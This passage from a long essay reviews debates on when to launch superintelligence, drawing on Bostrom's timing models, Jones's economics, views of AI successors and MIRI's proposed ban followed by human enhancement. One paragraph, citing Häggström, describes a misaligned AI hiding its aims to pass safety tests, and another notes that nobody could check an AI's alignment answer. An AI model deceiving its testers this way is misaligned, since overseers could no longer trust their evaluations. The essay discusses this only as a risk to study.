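where *p*₀ is the starting risk, *t* is the number of years until the launch, the first term is life before the launch and the second is the chance of a successful launch multiplied by the long life that follows. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). A risk that shrinks by 10% each year has a continuous rate *r* of about 10.5%, so the threshold is 18.6% and the wait from 50% is 9.4 years, close to the simplified answer. In this model, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

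The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
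| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recoded the model found the error, and the formula in Appendix A confirms the correction.

When the starting risk is high, the longest waits come with slow but real progress on safety. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and if it hardly improves at all, people would die waiting for a launch almost as dangerous as before.

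These waits are probably too short even for someone who cares only about existing people. They are based on a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. That rate would be right if people had an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying every year, but most people die old, and most people alive today aren't old yet. The best time to launch depends on the death rate at that moment. If it were 1% a year, the simplified formula would give a wait of 17 years, in which the risk would fall from 50% to 9%.

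### Impatience, better lives and caution

Few people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. Adding 3 percentage points to each annual death rate shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life in 3400 as much as next year.

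Discounting has less effect on timing if safety work progresses quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Better living conditions, by contrast, favor launching sooner. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 11.3-year wait shortens to 6.7 years. This effect has a limit, because once the benefit is large enough, the decision depends on the chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34%. A large gap in quality of life also reverses the effect of impatience, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

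People are also cautious about their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard function from economics, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is the amount of good life a person gets and γ measures aversion to risk. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from research on how people value years of life. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. With this adjustment, the 6.7 years become 8.4, and the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 21%.

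Someone with these preferences is still bold enough to accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little over two and a half times their remaining life. Without discounting, the function also has no upper limit, so a long enough life outweighs any risk short of certain death. Many people would refuse a 20% chance of dying today, however long a life they were offered in return. Their preferences imply that even an endless life is worth at most 1.25 times the one they have, and no γ below 1 can represent that limit.

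### A short pause just before deployment

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks safety progress would be uneven, because researchers currently have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. Once developers have an AGI they could deploy, researchers can study it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

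In his first scenario, the AGI is available immediately and the risk falls at these yearly rates:

- 70% for the first 0.3 years
- 25% for the next year
- 5% for the five years after that
- 2% from then on

The first 1.3 years of a pause nearly halve the risk, while the next five reduce it by less than a quarter. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the AGI starts with a 20% or 50% chance of killing everyone, and 6.3 years if it starts with an 80% chance. Launching after these pauses is still very dangerous. A starting risk of 50% is still about 26% after 1.3 years, but launching then is the best choice in the model because safety no longer improves fast enough to make up for the people who would die during a longer pause.

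A year of research is most useful once the finished system exists, so it can be better to reach that stage sooner. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and research would make moderate progress in the meantime. The best plan would then be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't treat it as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

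The plan works only if developers can keep a finished AGI under control while they study it and are willing to wait. According to Bostrom, the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years on its own without losing its lead.

He also models testing by developers who don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Developers can then launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the middle years is faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk.

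In this model, a dangerous system can't deliberately pass tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking both Bostrom and Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well understand its situation and hide its aims and abilities. If so, the most dangerous systems could have the best test results, and developers who relied on those results would launch them first.

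### Priority for the worst-off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls at 10% a year. By the simplified formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch now, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain than comfortable people.

Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for the odds of a safe launch to improve. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

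What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view of ageing would reverse this. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The old would then have little to gain from AGI and the young would have a lot to lose, so the launch should come significantly later. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that extra years look unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and decline. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers are good evidence that life at 80 is worth having, but weak evidence about the value of living to 900.

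### When the answer is never

In the basic model, never launching is best only if the risk is above 97% and safety work makes no progress. Someone who starts from 99% but expects the risk to fall by 10% a year should wait 16 years. With 3% discounting and no safety progress, never launching is best if the risk is above 44%. That threshold rises to 72% if life after the launch would be twice as good.

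For people alive today, some of the waits the model recommends amount to never. With 3% discounting, an 80% risk that falls by a tenth of a percent each year gives a best launch date 612 years from now. Nearly 2,000 of today's people are still alive by then in the model, but only because its death rate doesn't rise with age as it does in reality, where nobody would live that long.

If Stop AI's supporters are right about the control problem, the person-affecting argument also supports a permanent ban. For anyone who expects safety research to make real progress within a lifetime, the same argument counts against a ban.

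### Longer lives matter more than wealth

In Bostrom's summary, *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, has a utilitarian planner decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people now value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and need the extra money less. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain from one more year of AI then equals the expected loss. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, that happens after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling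 adds only half as much as the one before, it happens after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

In Jones's model, the tolerable risk is much larger if AI also reduces mortality. People who are already rich soon stop finding extra wealth worth a risk of death, but extra years of life directly offset the years that might be lost. Someone who expects AGI to bring mainly wealth should therefore be much more cautious than Bostrom's calculations suggest.

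### The 1,400 years

Bostrom's medical assumptions are speculative. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that he said on a podcast in November 2026 that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be "a quite conservative lower bound". It also notes that neither the podcast nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible.

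When readers complained that the number was arbitrary, Bostrom partly agreed, and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. He is right, because at a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years and a billion years are both worth about 33 years of life today.

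The highest risk worth taking depends more on how likely superintelligence is to cure ageing, and for how many people, than on how soon the cure arrives. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment, a case one reader raised, the average remaining life of humanity would rise by less than five hours. If a tenth of humanity received it and everyone else lived as they do now, the highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching would be 77%. If one person in a hundred received it, the figure would be 25%. The same figures apply if everyone would get the treatment but it has only a 10% or 1% chance of working. If everyone had to wait 20 years for treatment, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 95%.

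The model also leaves out fates worse than death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. Several readers drew the opposite conclusion, because survivors might live in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI.

He accepts that medical progress without AGI would reduce the harm of waiting. Some readers also suggested cryonics, since people who could be frozen and revived would lose less by dying before AGI is launched. He replied that current methods might already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles are formidable.

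### Whether delay costs lives

If superintelligence would cure ageing, launching it earlier might save people who would die during a ban. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant argued that a government that blocks AI development gravely harms the sick, much like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another called delayed medical progress a lost benefit rather than a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure.

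A ban is more like stopping a surgeon at gunpoint than like a surgeon retiring, because it uses force to stop people who are willing to do the work. But an ordinary surgeon endangers only the patient. If an operation had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the city, the police would be right to stop it, and few people would accuse them of killing the patient. Supporters of a ban ought to count the deaths that occur during a delay, but those deaths don't make them killers.

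How many lives a delay would lose also depends on whether launching AGI would have gone well. If the launch carried a 20% risk of extinction, then on average one in five of the people who died during the delay would have died anyway.

### Consent

A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". In his view, developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, a requirement that would in effect be a permanent ban.

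Bostrom had a partial answer for a reader who raised a similar point. He wrote that the patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the options, and that one can likewise analyse the consequences of launching superintelligence without settling who should decide. This justifies making the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Bostrom also expects that the processes that settle the matter in practice won't be the most legitimate ones.

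Majority consent would still let five billion people stake the lives of three billion who refused, and roughly two billion of the people at risk are children, who can't give informed consent. Governments impose some risks of death on people without asking them, for instance by allowing cars and power stations, but those risks are tiny, and the people who bear them mostly share the benefits. A 20% chance of killing everyone is thousands of times greater than any risk a safety regulator would allow.

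People who are dying could object that they never consented to a ban either. This objection has some force, though in most moral traditions killing someone is worse than leaving them without a cure that doesn't yet exist.

### Children, descendants and the end of humanity

A patient's family survives a failed operation, but if AI kills everyone, no more people will be born. Steven Levy raised the point about future births when he interviewed Bostrom for Wired, saying it made extinction very different from the ordinary deaths of everyone now alive. According to Futurism, Bostrom replied that this had long concerned him, but that the paper was about what would be best for people who already exist.

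One reader gave an example of what that question leaves out. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. But most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble even worse than the killing, since the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that egalitarians might object to the killing because it treats people so unequally. Both are reasons to object to the killing, but neither reduces the loss of all future generations if everyone dies.

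The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The paper considers family ties and concludes that they roughly cancel out, because grandparents who worry about their grandchildren would prefer a later launch, while young people who worry about their grandparents would prefer an earlier one. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom accepted that people have this wish, but said it belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had "lamely" put off.

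Häggström finds that postponement irresponsible, since a misaligned superintelligence may arrive before the second analysis does. He thinks Bostrom can always disown the conclusion by saying it merely follows from a person-affecting view, while policymakers and people like Amodei take it as encouragement. He expects that ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think you had lost your mind for asking.

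How much people care about humanity's future is disputed. One defender of the paper cited falling birth rates, weak climate policy and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about human extinction didn't consider it uniquely bad. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic argued that if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

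Even a mild concern for future generations changes the result. The reader who corrected the table also calculated when people would launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would launch after 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live 1,008 more years, down from 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of about 19%. Every launch in the basic model would come at least four years later, including all those that had been immediate. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, every launch would come at least 28 years later.

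## Whether AI minds could be acceptable successors to humanity

An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might run a civilisation of its own. If its minds could live good lives, a future without humans could still have value. Most arguments about extinction assume that nothing of value would come after it, which is reasonable for an asteroid but may not hold for AI. Two people can therefore agree on the chance that AI will end humanity and still disagree about how bad that would be.

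Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly ended their friendship over the dangers of AI. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts how Page called Musk a "specieist" at a birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). Musk didn't say what should happen to humans, but the philosopher Émile Torres, who quotes the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), notes that many people took it to mean that machines should replace them.

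### Three views of extinction

In 2025 Torres divided views about human extinction into three kinds. The classification distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards.

- Equivalence views: extinction is bad only insofar as going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short.
- Further-loss views: being extinct is an additional evil, because of everything that will now never happen.
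- Pro-extinctionist views: being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who think so still oppose killing anyone.

Longtermists usually hold a further-loss view. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version, arguing that the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying is much greater than that between peace and 99% dying. On an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, the deaths of the last 1% matter no more than those of any other 1%.

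Suppose AI replaces humanity peacefully over the next century or so. People come to prefer artificial companions, are convinced by the arguments against having children, and freely stop having them. Nobody dies early. The last human dies in comfort about 120 years from now, and AI systems continue scientific research and space settlement.

An equivalence view finds nothing wrong with this, provided that people freely chose it and the last generations weren't miserable. But it would be hard to tell whether a choice was free if a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The last generations might also be miserable. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what gives people's lives value depends on the expectation that others will live after them. A mathematician might be content for machines to continue her work, but machines would probably not satisfy someone who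 hoped for grandchildren.

Holders of further-loss views would disagree about a case in which machines replace humanity. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, would have nothing to regret if the machines lived at least as well as people would have, and in at least as great numbers. If the machines felt nothing, the utilitarian would consider the loss as large as if an asteroid had wiped out humanity. Someone who wants intelligent beings to complete a scientific theory of the universe would need the machines only to complete it, not to feel anything. Someone who values human singing, friendships and jokes would see a permanent loss whether or not the machines felt anything.

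Pro-extinctionists would also disagree. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the view, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument supports no longer having children, but it also implies that creating any machine that can suffer is wrong. Environmentalists who want humans gone for the sake of other species would have to consider how the machines affected the biosphere.

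Some writers would not call it human extinction if AI minds replaced biological humans. Bostrom has defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. People who agree that "human extinction" must never happen may therefore mean different things by it.

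### Barnett's argument against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, has used the possibility of AI successors to argue against the longtermist case for delaying AI. He takes that case to rest on two premises, that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than faster progress and that delaying AI would cut the risk. Barnett objects to the first because an AI takeover might not destroy the value of the future. Civilisation would continue under AI control, he argues, and a utilitarian who is impartial between species needs a reason to expect it to be worth less than one run by humans.

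He compares replacement by AI with the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone alive dies and people with somewhat different values inherit the world. He agrees that it would be terrible for everyone to die, but says this is because of the harm to the people who died, so deaths during a delay count too. By his figures, a ten-year pause that halved a 2% risk of extinction would lose about eight times as many existing lives as it saved, if AI could have prevented the deaths that occurred during the pause. He suspects that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the survival of the human species for its own sake.

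Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still consistently favour delay if they showed that AIs would lack consciousness, suffer terribly or pursue worse goals than people. He complains that advocates of delay rarely argue this.

How much his objection damages the longtermist case depends on *w*, the expected value of an AI-run future as a fraction of a human-run one. Take a billion-year future with no other dangers in it, and a ten-year delay that lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point. The delay costs ten years and saves, on average,

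0.01 × (1 − *w*) × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 × (1 − *w*) years.

Delay is worthwhile if *w*, the value of an AI-run future relative to a human-run one, is below 0.999999. A longtermist should therefore wait even if the AI-run future would be 99.9% as good. If *w* is 1 or more, the argument for waiting no longer holds.

Background risk makes the argument for delay much weaker. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay that reduces takeover risk by one percentage point only breaks even, assuming an AI-run future is worth nothing. If an AI-run future is worth half as much as a human one, the delay has to reduce takeover risk by two percentage points to break even. Barnett's objection is therefore most serious for a longtermist who already worries about pandemics and nuclear war.

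### Whether the machines would be conscious

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that various physicalist theories of consciousness, which treat the mind as a wholly physical process, imply that AIs will be conscious even if they don't share human preferences. Alexander is less sure, noting that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing resembling them, and that consciousness might accompany only a small subset of useful ways to process information. If so, machines could outcompete people and leave no conscious beings to enjoy the result.

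Barnett also answers such doubts by arguing that the usual case for AI risk assumes that AIs will have preferences, at least in a functional sense, so anyone who denies this has less reason to fear a takeover. But one of his critics pointed out that an AI could act as if it has preferences and still lack moral standing. A chess program reliably works towards checkmate, but hardly anyone thinks it minds losing. A much more capable system of the same kind could be as dangerous as a conscious one.

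Doubt about whether AIs would be conscious doesn't necessarily bring *w* below 1, either. If there is only a 10% chance that they would be conscious, but in that case they would produce 20 times as much wellbeing as humans, *w* is 2. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the same worry about systems that might exist soon. They write that if sentience is central to moral standing, the interests of AI systems might outweigh those of humans, perhaps through sheer numbers.

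AI minds are hard to count, however. Millions of copies of one model might be millions of individuals or a single mind in many places, and a utilitarian total could change a millionfold depending on which is true. Alexander says he would accept AI successors more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he isn't confident that a society of cooperating models would be more like a nation than a hive mind.

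### What the machines would want

Conscious machines could still be miserable, or spend the galaxy's resources on something pointless. Barnett thinks people know too little to assume that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, since it could as easily be far better. His critics answered that the uncertainty isn't symmetrical, because children share their parents' genes and culture, which gives each generation some assurance that the next will care about similar things, and nothing comparable ties an AI to its makers.

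Barnett expects AIs to have a good deal in common with people because of their training data. Reading everything humans have written certainly teaches a system what they value, but it may not make the system value the same things. That is the alignment problem, and the successors in question are mostly AIs for which alignment has failed. An AI that killed eight billion people would have shown how little it cared about them, which is some evidence that it would also neglect any other minds it created, though human conquerors have often been kind to their own children.

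Barnett also asked whose values his critics had in mind. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in their writing and seeing whether the arguments still sounded respectable. The substitution is a good test of prejudice but a weaker guide to what AIs will be like, because North Americans and other people are nearly identical biologically and can find out what each other enjoy by asking.

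*A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that people shouldn't discriminate against AIs for being made of silicon, and should give a specific ethical reason before treating them as property. This is a strong argument about how to treat AI minds once they exist, but it doesn't show that anyone should create them, because a decision not to build AGI discriminates against nobody. Deriving a duty to build AGI from equal treatment also requires the impersonal view of ethics.

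The belief that AI minds would have moral weight can be a reason to support a permanent ban on building them. A company that created a billion conscious workers, and could switch them off or make them work without rest, might be committing a wrong of unprecedented scale. If it freed them instead, humans would share the world with a population whose claims might outweigh their own.

### People who would welcome a successor

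Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who support their ageing parents for a while before leaving to seek their own fortunes. The economist Robin Hanson also thinks of AIs as descendants. In his essay "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear", he argues that people's distant biological descendants would probably seem alien to them too. Even if he is right, a biological future would probably change more slowly, and each generation would have some say in what the next one became.

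Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) uses the term "AI successionists" for people who regard AI as "our rightful heir", even if humans go extinct. One of the most active is Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and a podcast on what should come after humanity. He wants people to work out how to "define and create a worthy successor", meaning an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people ought to prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. The writer Robert Wright interviewed him for NonZero (2026) about whether sentience matters and what makes a successor worthy. Faggella's two criteria are consciousness and "autopoiesis", roughly the capacity to keep developing new powers and forms.

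Some distinguished scientists are sympathetic to the idea of AI successors. An episode of Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory* with the British cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

The writer David Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He accused them of a distaste for the human body and of believing that might makes right. The second accusation is fair to anyone who would accept whichever machine wins, but not to Faggella, because a powerful machine without consciousness would fail his test. His view also doesn't obviously favour haste, because nobody knows how to check a machine for consciousness. A company that launched a superintelligence this year would not know whether it had built a worthy successor or a very capable tool.

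*The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that the idea of AI as an acceptable successor to humanity spreads because it relieves the discomfort of people who are building something they believe could kill everyone. That may well be true of some AI developers, but it has no bearing on whether a conscious machine's life would be worth living.

### The case for a human future

Alexander could side with either Musk or Page in their quarrel, depending on how the future turns out. In his optimistic scenario, machines with recognisable hopes, art and politics settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly, while in his pessimistic one, a system with no inner life turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between by default, and would judge it by whether the machines were conscious individuals with curiosity and something like art. He notes that curiosity about physics is useful for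 almost any goal, but music seems to be an accident of how human brains developed, and ruthless optimisation might remove it.

Even if the machines met all these conditions, Alexander would still object to their replacing humanity by force. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than people, and they have dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would fight them, and compares calling that resistance speciesist to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He bases his objection on rights to life, liberty and property, which a superior civilisation would respect.

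Because the argument is about rights, it rules out conquest but not peaceful replacement. Alexander accepts this and says he would be most willing to see AI replace humanity if it did so without force. He concludes that the kinds of AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to won't appear by default.

Others think humans don't need to justify wanting humanity to continue. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that an AI which truly maximised value would be an acceptable replacement by utilitarian standards, but rejects replacement anyway because the author prefers their own kind, much as people prefer their own families. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treats keeping the future human as a moral axiom. He argues that present ethics stops making sense for sufficiently strange minds, because nobody can say what murder would mean to a being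 with infinite copies of itself.

Barnett doubts that most people care so much about the species. He imagines offering them a choice between a hundred years of utopia, followed by painless death and colonisation by sentient aliens, and two hellish years, followed by painful death and a new population of humans. He suspects that most would choose utopia. They probably would, but the two options differ enormously in how well they themselves would live, as well as in who would succeed them. A fairer test would give everyone alive the same life in both cases and vary only who came next.

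One possible compromise is to divide the universe between humans and AIs. An essay from the research group Forethought suggests that current human values could govern nearby space while AIs devote distant regions to producing as much value as possible. Settling even one galaxy in a hundred would be ample for humans, so neither side would give up much. However, the arrangement would last only as long as the stronger party kept to it.

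### Whether AI safety advocates are successionists too

Torres thinks successionism is much more widespread than the label suggests. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) distinguishes people who would let newly built AIs displace humanity from people who would turn themselves into digital beings, and argues that both groups would end the biological species. Torres places Sam Altman in the second group. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humans could fade into "an evolutionary tree branch" or work out "what a successful merge looks like".

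Alexander doubts that merging would do much good. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects people to be a similar burden by the time technology allows them to merge with AI.

Torres's most serious accusation, made in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares hide from their readers that they eventually want superintelligence and that they care only about "final extinction", in which humanity dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres says they would tolerate "terminal extinction", in which the species disappears but has successors. Yudkowsky did tell the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about a better organism replacing him, and added: "I'm concerned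 that the organism won't be better." He told Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun.

These remarks show that Yudkowsky shares an important premise with the successionists, that a future doesn't have to be human to be valuable, but not that he wants humans to die. He said that people do not face such a trade-off, and accepting a terrible outcome in a hypothetical dilemma is different from wanting it. Torres has better evidence from another conversation, in which Yudkowsky wondered whether people in their present form were "too sad in some ways" and mused about clearing them off the Earth to leave it as a park.

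A few conversations with one man, even an influential one, are weak evidence about a whole field. Most AI safety advocates say they want humans to survive, and many want them to stay in charge. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have both rejected plans to hand control to AI, according to *Being Against Handoverism*. Even people who expect humans to lose control often hope that humans will survive. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI would be much better than his greatest fear, "that we might all die".

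Torres calls the hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side the "coexistence view" and considers it implausible. Torres argues that humans would be useless to their successors and would take up resources that "superior" minds could use, so the successors would have no reason to keep them for long. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that captured the rest could leave the whole planet to humans and lose almost no energy. Successors might still take Earth's share if they were indifferent to people, but even slight concern would be enough for them to leave it. Most alignment researchers say they are trying to make AI care about people.

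## Banning superintelligence now in order to build it later

Torres charges that Yudkowsky and Soares hide their hopes for superintelligence. That may be true of their book, but its companion website states those hopes openly. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, published there, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would "personally consider it a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, happily reported in a tweet that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point, if people could steer it properly.

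They want a worldwide ban anyway because they think the race will almost certainly kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. By that estimate, a ban is the better bet if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of leading to an aligned superintelligence, even if the ban is more likely to last forever.

At that level of risk, a long ban can also be best for people alive today. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching now at a 90% risk gives each person 140 expected years. Waiting 50 years for a perfectly safe launch gives about 430, even though seven in ten of today's people die during the wait. A permanent ban gives 40. A ban is therefore better than launching now if it has at least a 26% chance of leading to that safe launch.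 If the risk today were only 50%, launching now would give 700 years, more than any 50-year ban could.

Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He writes that delay would lead to more deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". He thinks the sick have better odds with gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrowly focused AI and brain preservation. He is right that humanity can wait. But a 50-year ban would deny the benefits of superintelligence to someone who is now 70, unless brain preservation works.

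### From a halt to an aligned superintelligence

If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the book's website, describes what could follow a ban:

1. Governments shut down frontier AI development everywhere.
2. Biotechnologists raise some people's intelligence one or two steps beyond that of Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
3. A large number of these people work on alignment for years or decades.
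4. Once they understand the problem well enough, they design a superintelligence that they know to be aligned.

In the last step, the enhanced researchers would build their systems from parts they understood. Developers today instead "grow" systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output looks right, without knowing how the result works.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the ban first because they don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against the AI industry, so enhancement wouldn't help against a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They call enhancement the most promising of several options and say that people who dislike it can still join them in shutting down the AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, sets out a draft treaty that leaves the later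 steps open. The treaty would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risks, and would preserve access to today's safe applications.

Yudkowsky wants smarter researchers because he doubts that ordinary ones could recognise a solution. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that researchers without upgrades would work for a hundred years, pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. The website compares them to alchemists, who often felt certain they were about to make gold. It also rejects the popular alternative of asking AI to solve alignment, arguing that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and that nobody could check its answer.

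Several people who share MIRI's fears think this is too gloomy. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one commenter estimated that only ten to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Another suggested trying a training programme of several years before giving up on unenhanced researchers. A third had argued in 2011 that human enhancement should come first, when MIRI still expected to solve alignment quickly by itself, and now suspected MIRI of being overconfident again, this time about how hard the problem is. If these commenters are right, a ban might need to last only ten or 20 years.

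The ban would have to last much longer if it were meant to allow time for human enhancement. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists possible methods, including repeated rounds of embryo selection, gene editing in embryos or adults, and brain-computer interfaces. One participant in the MIRI discussion thought that embryo selection would take decades or generations and that gene editing was hopeless, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Another replied that geneticists already know enough variants to add about 30 IQ points by editing embryos, though probably far fewer by editing adults.

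If scores kept their usual bell curve, a gain of thirty points would raise the share of people above 160 from about one in 32,000 to one in 44, so 100,000 edited children would include some 2,300 of them instead of three. But children born in 2035 would not be doing research until about 2060, and if they then needed 20 or 30 years to solve alignment, governments would have to enforce the ban until the 2080s. A high IQ also does not guarantee the judgement to know when one's own theory is wrong, which Yudkowsky thinks today's researchers lack.

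Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail.

### The case for trusting enhanced humans

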